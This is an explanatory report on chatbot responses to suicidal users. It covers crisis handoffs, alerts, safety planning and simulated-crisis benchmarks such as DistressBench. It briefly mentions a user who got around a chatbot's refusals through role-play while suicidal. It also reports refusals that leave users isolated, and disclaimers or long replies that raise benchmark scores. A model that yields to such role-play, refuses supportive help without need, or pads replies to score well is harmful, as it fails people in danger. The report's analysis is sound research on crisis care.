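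People at higher risk also seem less keen on being referred or handed over. Varadarajan and colleagues asked respondents to rank six replies to a message disclosing suicidal thoughts. Three offered crisis resources or a human connection, and three continued or adapted the conversation. The researchers calculated a score by subtracting the average rank of the resource and handoff replies from that of the other three. Scores could range from +3, for someone who ranked all the resource and handoff replies on top, to −3.

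| Group | Preference for resources or handoff |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

On average, the highest-risk group was close to neutral about an immediate connection to a human, not opposed to it, though an average near zero can hide strong views on both sides. Across the whole sample, 21.8% ranked this option first and 24.8% ranked it last. The most popular reply acknowledged what the person had said and then gave crisis resources. Participants were responding to a hypothetical message, so their rankings are weak evidence of what would keep someone safe, but they are a reason to ask people before transferring them.

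### Trials that address people's objections

A company could keep the same hotline number and try to change what users believe about calling it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested this in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*. The trial ran for six weeks in 2017 on Koko, an anonymous app where users help one another with stressful situations. Software and human moderators flagged 1,580 users as possibly in crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services. The control group then carried on as usual. The app asked the treatment group how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8% said "very likely".

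The others saw a menu of common objections. They most often chose "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police called (42.5%), having thoughts that were too intense (30.7%), distrusting professionals (19.7%) and not having a phone (13.7%). Tapping an objection opened a short reply that acknowledged the worry and corrected any misconception. Someone afraid of the police, for example, learned that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

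At follow-up, typically 11 hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had used a crisis service. That is one additional user for every 11 people. But only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up. If everyone who stayed silent had used nothing, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one additional user for every 23. (The paper gives the ratio between those two rates as 1.20, but the percentages themselves give 1.27.)

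It is not clear which part of the exchange helped. The app never asked the control group how likely they were to use the services, and the question alone may have prompted some people to use them. Reading more of the replies, or any particular reply, was not associated with using a service.

Later trials had conflicting results. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, studied social media users whom the platforms had flagged and sent to Koko. Van der Burgt (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested tailored messages on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention line. Participants in that trial had severe suicidal thoughts and had said they were not very likely to contact the line.

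| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | List of services, with or without an exchange about objections | Reported using a crisis service | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 988 number or a one-minute enhanced response | Reported using the resources provided | 38.6% | 78.0% |
| Van der Burgt | General advice or a message tailored to the person's objection | Clicked a direct link to the helpline | 35.7% | 33.1% |

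The large effect in Cohen's trial needs careful interpretation because one group received a hotline number and the other an enhanced response, so "using the resources" may not have required the same effort from both. The people who got the enhanced response also became somewhat less hopeless over the next ten minutes than those who got the number, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether they were safer later. Robert Morris, a co-founder of Koko, is an author of both trials with positive results.

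The Dutch trial used a stronger measure because it recorded what people did instead of relying on self-reports. Its tailored messages made no detectable difference to clicks, although people who read them rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 out of 5, against 2.55).

A design difference might explain part of the conflict. In Van der Burgt's trial, both groups were asked why they did not want to talk to a counsellor, whereas in the first Koko trial only the treatment group was asked about its intentions and objections. If being asked is what helps, the Dutch control group had that help too. About a third of these reluctant people clicked the link, while fewer than 10% of people who take the site's ordinary self-test go on to its contact page. However, the comparison is rough because the trial also ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline",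 and its participants were volunteers.

A chatbot could reasonably ask what puts a user off calling and respond truthfully to those concerns. Asking takes little time, and the user may turn out to need a text line, childcare or a different person to talk to. The evidence does not support expecting a large rise in calls.

### Six stronger steps

All of these steps do more than display a number. They differ mainly in how much the user still has to do and whether the user can refuse.

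| Step | What triggers it | Consent needed | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tap calling | Signs of a suicide or self-harm crisis | The user taps the button | Gemini |
| Drafting a message to a friend | A user who wants to tell someone but cannot find the words | The user approves and sends it | ChatGPT suggests conversation starters to users with a trusted contact |
| Warm handoff | A stated intention to act soon, or a request for a person | The user agrees at the time | No AI company known to offer it in early 2026 |
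| Trusted contact | A serious suicide concern that a reviewer has confirmed | The user and the contact both agree in advance | ChatGPT, for adults |
| Parental alert | Signs of acute distress in a teenager | Parent and teenager have linked accounts | ChatGPT |
| Emergency services | An immediate danger to life that nothing milder can address | None, if the danger is great enough | No AI company known to do this for self-harm in early 2026 |

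**One-tap calling** means the user doesn't have to remember a number, leave the conversation or dial. Google lets Gemini users call, text or chat with a crisis line, or open its website, from the same panel. The text and chat options suit people who have no phone or don't want to call. But the user still has to press the button, and the call can fail if the line is busy or does not serve their country. Google has promised $30 million over three years to help hotlines around the world expand their capacity, which is sensible if chatbots will send them more people.

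**Drafting a message** addresses the fear of being a burden more directly. The chatbot might ask who feels safe to talk to, then offer something like "I'm having a bad night. Could you ring me? You don't have to fix anything." Varadarajan and colleagues suggest this, along with rehearsing a difficult conversation and asking whether the other person is free. They cite experiments by Zhao and Epley, who found that people underestimate how willing others are to help and overestimate the inconvenience. Those experiments did not involve people in a suicidal crisis, so they provide only limited reassurance.

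A draft message can fail by being too mild, since a friend who reads "rough day, call me sometime" may wait until the weekend to call. The friend may also be asleep, and a user who already feels like a burden could take the silence as proof. A chatbot should therefore ask for a second name before the user sends anything, and should never promise how someone will respond. Some users have no safe person to name. One of Ajmani's respondents had only a boyfriend for support, and the respondent's problems were with him. In Varadarajan's survey, 16.3% of respondents had no support except AI, and 70% of that group had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

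A **warm handoff** connects the user directly to the next helper. With the user's agreement, the chatbot would open a line to a counsellor, pass on a short summary the user had approved, and stay until the counsellor replied. The user would not have to start a new call or explain everything again. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. In those cases a healthcare provider made the introduction, and it is not yet known whether a chatbot can do it as well. The telehealth provider described earlier used something close to a warm handoff, with software that passed crisis messages straight to specialists.

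A handoff depends on a counsellor being free. If the user waits 40 minutes in a queue, the chatbot has to keep supporting them, and a dropped connection may feel like a second rejection. An unwanted transfer could also drive away someone who chose a chatbot because it was not a person. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to someone trained to assess the risk. That is a good argument for offering the transfer early and more than once, but it is not evidence that forcing it would work.

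A **trusted contact** lets users decide at a calmer time whom to involve in a crisis. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that an adult user can name one other adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring later finds signs of a serious suicide risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers may read the conversation only after this notice. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message, without chat details, saying that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asking the contact to get in touch.

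The main weakness is that the user has to set this up beforehand. NPR warned in September 2026 that the setup could be difficult for someone already in crisis. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 in every 100 users who will become suicidal name a contact, and that 90% of those contacts accept. The system detects 80% of the crises, reviewers confirm 80% of those, and half of the contacts see the message in time. Then:

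100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 3

Three people in 100 would hear from their contact in time. Perfect detection and review would raise this only to between four and five, while persuading half of users to name a contact would raise it to 14. A company should therefore focus on enrolling users, for example by mentioning the feature when a user first asks for emotional support.

Other gaps remain even for users who enrol. Human review can be too slow for a short crisis, and the contact may be unreachable. A message without details protects privacy but leaves the contact to guess how urgent the danger is. The feature is also unavailable in business and university workspaces. The help page mentions only suicide, although OpenAI's launch announcement referred to self-harm more generally. Neither page describes alerts for psychosis or mania.

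**Parental alerts** work much the same way for teenagers, but a parent is not always the person the teenager would have picked. The alerts can fail silently, as they did in the Common Sense Media tests, and a teenager can avoid them by using a different chatbot or an account registered to an adult. An alert can also cause harm if the parent is violent, or if the conversation reveals something the teenager had kept private, such as being gay in a hostile household.

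**Emergency services** are the last resort. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that contacted the police about self-harm. They quote OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it might tell the police about imminent threats to other people but did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

An emergency call can save a life when someone has already acted or is about to. But a chatbot company may not know where the user is, and it cannot see what is happening there. Police officers who arrive with little information may frighten the user or make the situation more dangerous, and a hospital admission can leave children or a sick relative without care. In most serious cases, it is better to connect the user to a crisis counsellor, who can talk to them and call emergency services if necessary. A direct call from the company to emergency services makes sense only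 when the danger is immediate, the user will not speak to anyone, and the company has a reliable location.

### Whether alerts discourage people from speaking

Alerts help only if people continue to say how they feel, and the fears described above are good reason to worry that some will stop. In the first Koko trial, more than two in five people who explained their reluctance did not want the police called. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that young people often avoid in-person mental health services partly because they expect their caregivers to become involved automatically. These findings are about hotlines and clinics, though, and do not measure how many people would stop confiding in a chatbot because it might alert someone.

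Such a measurement would have to show whether the benefit of compulsory alerts outweighs the harm from users who stop confiding. Suppose 100 suicidal users would confide in a chatbot that never alerts anyone, and each gains one unit of benefit from its reply. Compulsory alerts give everyone who still confides another half a unit, because somebody checks on them. The total rises from 100 units to 120 (80 × 1.5) if 20 users stop confiding, but falls to 90 (60 × 1.5) if 40 do. In this example, the alerts do more good than harm as long as fewer than a third of users stop confiding.

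That limit is probably too generous. It doesn't account for false alarms, and it weights all users equally, though the people most likely to go silent may be those in the greatest danger. Varadarajan's preference scores are slight evidence of this. But an alert might occasionally save a life, which would be worth far more than half a unit.

Consent reduces the problem, because a person who has named a friend in advance has less reason to fear that the friend will be told something, and a person who dislikes the idea can decline and still talk freely. But the measure misses many of the people who hide their thoughts from everyone. Rottenberg died before ChatGPT had this feature, and nobody can know whether she would have used it.

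OpenAI warns users before a review, which is fair to them, but users can remove their contact at any time, so someone determined to avoid help could presumably do so as soon as the warning appears. A one-day delay before a removal takes effect would prevent this, provided users had agreed to the delay when they signed up and could cancel it immediately if the contact became unsafe. Some users would decline to enrol on those terms, so the delay should be optional.

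Companies should also tell users exactly who might learn what about them. A user who is told only that "we may take action" may imagine police coming to their home. The Koko app could tell its users that emergency visits were rare, but a chatbot company can offer similar reassurance only if it is true of its own product. The company would also have to make sure the reassurance stayed true when it later added new alerts.

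Compulsory alerts are easier to defend for children than for adults, because parents are responsible for their children's safety and a child may be unable to arrange help alone. But teenagers may also be more likely than adults to stop talking if they expect an alert. Letting them choose an aunt, a teacher or a school counsellor as the first person alerted, with a parent as the fallback in an emergency, might keep more of them talking. ChatGPT does not offer teenagers this choice. Its trusted contact feature is for adults, and OpenAI directs younger users to parental controls.

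## Limits, delays and supportive replies

A friend may be asleep when an alert arrives, and a crisis line may be busy. A company can also change what its chatbot does, which may protect a user who never contacts anyone. The best evidence for this approach comes from outside AI, from means restriction, which aims to prevent suicide by making lethal methods harder to reach.

### Barriers and signs at high-risk sites

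Suicides happen repeatedly at some public places. Local authorities have put up physical barriers and signs with helpline numbers, and sent patrols so that somebody is more likely to step in. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Too and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 studies of such measures. The table shows how far the yearly number of suicides at the sites fell, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

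| Measure | Alone or with other measures | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting access, for example with a barrier | 91% (73–97%) | 93% (81–98%) |
| Encouraging people to seek help, for example with signs | 51% (17–71%) | 61% (20–81%) |
| Making it likelier that someone intervenes, for example with patrols | 47% (11–69%) | No studies |

Barriers had by far the largest effect, probably because they work even when a person is sure that nobody can help. But signs seem to help too, and this is some of the best evidence that a message can reach people in a suicidal crisis. A sign at such a place appears at the right moment, and few people will have seen it often enough to stop noticing it.

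The benefit from signs is less certain than that from barriers. Nobody assigned these measures to sites at random, and authorities tend to act after an unusually high number of deaths, when deaths would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. That fall could explain part of a 50% drop but could hardly explain a 90% drop.

### Whether people go elsewhere

A common objection to barriers is that a determined person will find another place or method. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) looked for this shift in studies that also counted deaths elsewhere. These are its results for restricting access alone.

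| Suicides counted | Change afterwards | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the site itself | 91% fewer | 79% to 96% fewer |
| At nearby sites of the same kind | 1% fewer | 28% fewer to 38% more |
| At other sites of the same kind | 1% fewer | 24% fewer to 29% more |
| At sites of a different or unspecified kind | 19% more | 10% fewer to 58% more |
| By the method typical of the site, anywhere | 23% fewer | 8% to 35% fewer |
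| By other methods | 4% more | 10% fewer to 22% more |
| All suicides | 3% fewer | 17% fewer to 14% more |

People do not seem to have moved to similar sites or switched methods in large numbers. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers had found more deaths at other sites, but that result came mainly from one older study, whose researchers found no such change after following the area for longer.

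The last row is consistent with barriers saving some lives. In some areas, the method typical of the site accounted for only about 5% of all suicides. Reducing that 5% by 23% lowers the total by about 1%, which is far too little to detect when the estimate could be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. Too and colleagues conclude that the displacement argument is probably false. That is reasonable for similar sites, but their results don't rule out some increase at sites of other kinds. Most of the studies also did not adjust for population growth or existing trends.

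One explanation for the lack of displacement is that people choose a particular place for its reputation or its meaning to them. In Australian research that Too and colleagues cite, more than 70% of people who died at well-known sites lived over five kilometres away. A person who only wants information may not be attached to a chatbot in this way, and a search engine is much easier to reach than another site.

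### A drug alert that was hard to override

Friction can work and still cause harm. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues showed this in a 2010 paper on hospital prescribing. Patients who take a certain blood thinner with a certain antibiotic are much more likely to bleed, but doctors often dismissed the standard warnings about drug combinations. The researchers built what they called a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, it blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

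Researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of the new alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group. The ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the new alert seemed so obviously better that it would be wrong to deny it to anyone. After six months, the board stopped the trial because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none of them came to harm.

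The new alert appeared 194 times. Doctors dropped 111 orders, compared with about 26 expected at the old rate, so the alert stopped roughly 85 more orders but caused four delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the trial did not measure. It counted an order as a success if the doctor did not repeat it within ten minutes, even if the doctor had given up on a drug the patient urgently needed.

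Most alerts don't cause this problem. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But it also describes a case where surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics.

A chatbot that delays or blocks a request can fail in the same way. A parent whose toddler has swallowed something from a kitchen cupboard needs an answer at once, but their question may resemble one from a person planning to harm themselves. A company that counts only the dangerous requests it blocked will not learn that it also delayed or blocked the parent's.

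### Withholding dangerous details

A chatbot's refusal to describe a suicide method works a little like a barrier, because it withholds the information whether or not the user wants help. OpenAI says ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and shows local crisis resources. More broadly, the company's approach is to refuse the unsafe part of a request and answer the rest where it safely can, so a student could still get help with an essay on suicide prevention. Google's policy was more restrictive in February 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. If a message was high-risk, Gemini would redirect the user to crisis resources and not continue the conversation.

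The site studies are the closest evidence that withholding details might prevent deaths, but the comparison is loose because a barrier stops everyone, while a user can reword a question or look elsewhere. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who used role-play to get around a chatbot's refusals while actively suicidal. Still, a refusal causes some delay, and severe suicidal states often ease within hours.

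Refusals can also hurt users. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) quotes users who found them "arbitrary" or had to "fight with AI to get empathy". It argues that a scripted refusal may leave a distressed person more isolated, and thereby raise the physical risk it was meant to lower. This is plausible, but the paper's quotations do not test it.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health workers, and interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had had a chatbot refuse them. All participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among mental health workers, both close to the midpoint of 4. Together, the two groups expected the effect to be slightly harmful in the first few hours (3.49)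 and neutral over the longer term (4.07).

These averages are milder than the quotations suggest, even though the researchers took their examples from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly post about bad experiences. The gap between users and professionals could easily be chance, though, because there were so few participants. The interviews are more useful for design. Participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits before refusing, check what the user means, use a supportive tone, suggest help that suits the person, and keep supporting them afterwards. Such a reply might be: "I won't go into that, but I'm glad you told me. What happened tonight?"

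### Responding to delusions and panic

A user who believes that strangers are sending them signals may want the chatbot to agree. A safer reply takes the fear seriously without confirming the belief, as in OpenAI's example about aircraft and stolen thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz similarly describe clinicians who accept that a patient feels like a burden and then suggest looking at the evidence together.

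It is hard for chatbots to respond well to delusions because their training rewards agreeable answers. Memory can make this worse by carrying a delusion from one conversation into the next. Anthropic uses automated audits to look for replies that go along with a user's hopeless thoughts. These audits examine the chatbot's text, so they cannot show whether a better reply shortens an episode of psychosis. Flatly contradicting the user could also backfire if they decide that the chatbot is part of a plot. It is probably better to ask about sleep and fear, and to suggest contacting someone the user still trusts, than to argue about the delusion.

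For panic, ChatGPT offers grounding exercises, which direct attention to the user's surroundings. In a common version, the user names five things they can see, four they can touch, and so on down to one. The exercise is simple and can be done immediately, which suits a person under stress. Dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment with good evidence for reducing self-harm and suicide attempts, teaches related skills such as paced breathing, but patients learn them over time from a therapist. It also uses these skills mainly for urges to self-harm without suicidal intent, and suicidal thoughts may call for more intensive safety planning.

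A breathing exercise could be the wrong response to someone who has said they intend to die. It may help by calming them enough to keep talking, or it may make them feel dismissed. They may also feel better for half an hour and put off telling anyone. A chatbot that offers an exercise should also ask about suicide, and ask again when the exercise is over.

### Safety planning

A safety plan is a short written list that a person can follow when a crisis begins. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* gives the usual six parts:

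1. the person's own warning signs
2. things they can do alone to cope
3. people and places that take their mind off suicide
4. friends or relatives they can ask for help
5. professionals and crisis services
6. ways to make lethal methods harder to reach

A hotline number covers only part of the fifth.

Barbara Stanley of Columbia University and her colleagues published the best-known study in 2018. According to Psychiatric News (2018), it covered 1,640 adults who came to nine emergency departments for US veterans after a suicidal crisis and did not need to stay in hospital. Five departments offered safety planning and follow-up phone calls, and four gave their usual care. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* reports that, over six months, patients offered the planning and calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behaviour and roughly twice as likely to attend an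 outpatient mental health appointment.

Stanley's study was not randomised. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers identified the four comparison departments retrospectively, so the two groups of hospitals may have differed in their staff, patients or nearby care. Patients in the planning group also received an average of 3.7 calls, so the study cannot separate the effect of the plan from that of a person ringing to ask how they were.

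*Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial, which was randomised. The researchers recruited people in two American jails who had recently attempted suicide or intended to, and followed the 655 who were released. All received extra monitoring and emergency referrals, and half were also assigned a clinician who helped them write a safety plan and then phoned them. Over the next year, this group averaged 1.82 suicide events per person (attempts, preparations and related hospital stays), compared with 3.11 in the other group, a reduction of 42% (confidence interval 22% to 55%).

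Most people in the planning group still had at least one event. About 45% had none all year, compared with 47% of the comparison group. The main difference was among people with ten or more events, who made up 3.5% of the planning group and 8.6% of the comparison group. The overall result held when the researchers capped the most extreme counts, so a few people with very high counts do not explain it. Planning seems to have helped people avoid repeated crises, which makes sense for a tool that people have to learn to use.

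The trial also tested planning and calls together. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* reports that plans generally appear to work better with follow-up. The evidence is thinner for children and teenagers. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* found only five randomised trials, all with a moderate risk of bias.

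A chatbot could help a user write a plan by asking about each part and saving the answers where the user can find them. The best time to do this is on a calm day or the day after a bad night. During a crisis, the chatbot could bring up the saved plan and suggest one step from it. It could also check in the next day if the user has agreed, though a message from software may mean much less than a call from a clinician they have met.

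A chatbot could easily turn the safety plan into a promise. Doctors once asked patients to sign "no-suicide contracts", agreeing not to harm themselves. *Safety Planning*, a review of planning at hospital discharge, found no evidence that these contracts worked, and warns that patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the doctor. A chatbot that says "promise me you'll be here tomorrow" to a user who is attached to it gives that user the same reason to hide them.

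Safety filters may also get in the way of the sixth part. To help someone make their home safer, a chatbot has to ask in general terms what they have thought of using, and perhaps suggest that a relative keep it for a while. A model that refuses to discuss methods at all would leave out the step closest to means restriction. The company needs to train the model to talk about keeping a method out of reach while still refusing to explain how it works.

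### Changing a companion's personality

Companion chatbots often play a character with a name, a past and apparent feelings. When a user is in danger, a company could suspend this persona and have a plainer assistant reply instead of a "girlfriend" or "best friend". The idea assumes that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding the vector in this study made the model warm, humorous and ready to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths, from coldest to warmest,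 and had them chat with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

Users of the warm versions scored higher on every measure of attachment. On scales from 0 to 100, they felt 10.3 points more understood than users of the cold versions, 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and 5.8 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. But after a month their emotional and social health was no better. The warm versions also lost appeal with use, starting 11 points more engaging than the cold ones and finishing only four points ahead.

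Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting, not the warmest, possibly because people found the warmest version excessive. A company that halved the warmth of an effusive companion might therefore make users more attached to it. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the peak.

Coldness also had a drawback. At the end of the month, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. With the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% with the other four versions.

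The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's style changes attachment, at least in the general public over a month. It is much weaker evidence for suspending a persona during a crisis, because each participant kept the same version throughout. A user who has confided in a character for a year could feel they had lost someone if it were suddenly replaced. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of people in distress after their companion apps went down or changed.

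Giving the chatbot a less intimate style from the start would be safer. If a crisis does call for a change, the chatbot could drop the romance and the claims to feelings but keep its name, gentle tone and memory of what the user has just said. It should also explain the change, because users may otherwise blame themselves.

### Pausing or ending a session

Users can ignore a reminder to take a break, but not a lock on the conversation. The evidence on barriers and drug alerts does not show that losing access to a conversation makes a suicidal person safer. A barrier keeps people away from a lethal danger, whereas a chatbot may also be a comfort.

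Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in crisis may itself cause harm, because it amounts to abandoning them. They also point out that a company can end a chat and display a crisis number without giving clinically adequate support. Their comparison covers six developers of general-purpose models and leaves out companion apps, where ending a chat may hurt most. Some of those apps have the opposite problem, the manipulative goodbyes described earlier.

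Limits make more sense as a routine that a user has chosen on a calm day, such as no chatting after midnight. Even then, a user who reaches the limit while describing suicidal thoughts should be able to continue until someone else is with them in person or on the phone. Companies will face this situation under California's one-hour default limit for children.

### When the user says no

A supportive reply is hardest to get right after the user has turned down help. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues had a scripted user tell 17 chatbots about suicidal thoughts, decline each suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then change the subject to medieval history. They ran 2,550 such conversations in September 2026.

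Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. When the user told Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, that they would rather keep talking to it, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

Both approaches have faults. The chatbots that stopped sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, which could deepen the reliance that worries critics of companion apps. Among these, the four Claude models still asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during this stage. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referrals but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. GPT-5.6 Luna sustained an average of 8.17 refusals and then asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after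 the change of subject.

In all five cases where the researchers compared two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner. In OpenAI's two pairs, persistence fell by about half. The researchers cannot tell from the audit why this happened. Companies may have responded to complaints about nagging and rejection, or the change may be a side effect of other training. The researchers tested the chatbots through developer interfaces, so they did not see the extra safeguards in consumer apps, such as Claude's crisis banner.

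Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 2.0% asked why the user was refusing it. Suicide prevention courses for the public teach people to ask this, and the Koko app asked its reluctant users something similar. Nepal and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested which kind of persistence gets people to accept help.

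## Testing how AI models respond to simulated crises

Nepal and colleagues could test 17 chatbots in thousands of conversations about suicide because the users were simulated. Most of what outsiders know about how chatbots handle a crisis comes from simulations like these, which are inexpensive, safe and easy to repeat. Researchers can use them to check whether a chatbot wrote what clinicians think it should, but not to find out what a person in danger would have done after reading the reply.

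### How a simulated test works

A test needs a simulated user, a chatbot, a rubric and a judge. The simulated user may be a script that a clinician wrote, or a second AI model that plays a character and reacts to each reply. The rubric lists what a good reply should contain, and clinicians usually write or edit it. The judge, a person or another AI model, compares the chatbot's reply with the rubric.

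Researchers can simulate a user in crisis with a script or with another AI model. A script gives every chatbot the same messages, but it can't adapt to the chatbot's replies. An AI model playing the user can adapt, though perhaps not as a person in a real crisis would. Chatbots also answer the same message differently each time, so researchers repeat their tests. *Beyond Simulations* describes a test in which researchers asked four models the same 30 suicide-related questions, 100 times each, for a total of 12,000 answers.

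### Scoring a reply in DistressBench

In *DistressBench* (2026), Rein, Oathout and colleagues tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. Most of the team work at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The user sends one message in 299 conversations and three in nearly all the others.

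Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria. An AI model drafted most of the rubrics from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added many of their own, and gave each one a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. Three AI judges decide whether the chatbot's last reply meets each criterion, and the majority wins. The score for a conversation is:

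*S* = Σ(*wᵢ* × *ℓᵢ*) ÷ Σ*wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *ℓᵢ* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. A model's overall score is its average over all 718 conversations, each run three times.

In an invented example, a user writes that they can't see the point of going on and are alone tonight. The chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry you're hurting this much. It sounds as though you may be thinking about suicide. You can call or text 988 at any hour." The rubric below is also invented.

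| Criterion | Dimension | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the user may be suicidal | Identification | 18 | Yes |
| Responds with warmth | Compassion | 10 | Yes |
| Gives the 988 crisis line | Resources | 18 | Yes |
| Urges the user to have someone with them tonight | Resources | 14 | No |
| Suggests a way to calm down now | De-escalation | 12 | No |
| Does not lecture | Avoiding moralising | 8 | Yes |
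| Contains nothing dangerous | Avoiding harm | 15 | Yes |
| Says that the chatbot is not a clinician | Disclaimers | 5 | No |

The reply scores 69 out of 100 on the weighted criteria. Urging the user to find company would add 14 points, and including a disclaimer would add 5.

### Scores and the recognition-action gap

The median model scored 71.4%, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, which shows that the criteria can be met. But the clinicians prepared those replies with the rubric in front of them, so their score doesn't show how they would do under the same conditions as the models.

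| Dimension | Median model | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harm | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identification | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models were good at leaving out lectures and dangerous details but much less reliable at suggesting steps to reduce the user's distress or directing the user to suitable help. A test that only checked for refusals would have missed this weakness. Scores hardly rose with urgency, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning to act and 71.9% when the user had begun.

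Rein and colleagues then measured how often a model recognised a crisis but left out a step towards help. In 36,337 scored conversations, the final reply met all the identification criteria, but in 12,824 of these (35.3%) it missed at least one resources criterion. This recognition-action gap was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

The invented reply above gives the right number but would fall into the gap because it does not urge the user to find company. In a sample of 200 gap conversations, 94.5% still encouraged the user to contact some source of human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route to help, which is about 2% of the crises that models recognised (0.055 × 0.353) if the sample is typical.

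In 62% of the gap conversations, the final reply met none of the resources criteria. In 18% of the sample, the final reply offered no route to human help, often because the chatbot had mentioned one earlier and did not repeat it. The gap also excludes conversations in which the model missed an identification criterion, about a third of those where the researchers could have measured the gap.

### Credit for disclaimers and long replies

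A low score for disclaimers may not leave users worse off. A typical disclaimer criterion requires a reply to state that the chatbot is not a clinician or cannot replace one. Judges check whether the statement is present, but nobody checks whether it changes what users do. In the experiments described earlier, general disclaimers had weak and inconsistent effects on behaviour.

Disclaimers are common in the rubrics partly because the drafting model had to write one criterion for each of the seven dimensions, whether or not the conversation called for it. Clinicians deleted some of the disclaimer criteria and cut the weight of the rest to about 5% of the total. Even so, a company could raise the median model's score by about 4.6 points (0.05 × 0.917) by adding a one-sentence disclaimer to every reply. That would move the model from 13th place to seventh without any evidence that users were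 safer. The present ranking stays the same without the disclaimer criteria, but a later one could depend on them if companies trained their models to do well on the test.

Long replies also have an advantage because they have more room to meet criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, versus 320 for the typical model. When the researchers adjusted for length, it fell from first place to seventh. They think the adjustment is probably too harsh, since contacts and safety steps take up space. But a user under stress may get more from a much shorter reply, even if it meets fewer criteria.

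Some omissions may reflect a different standard for a good reply. Rein and colleagues also showed models their own replies beside reference replies that met a criterion the models had missed. For 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify which reply met the criterion when told what the criterion was, but did not choose that reply as the better message. The experiment does not show whether the models or the clinicians had the better standard.

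### VERA-MH and the study of 29 chatbots

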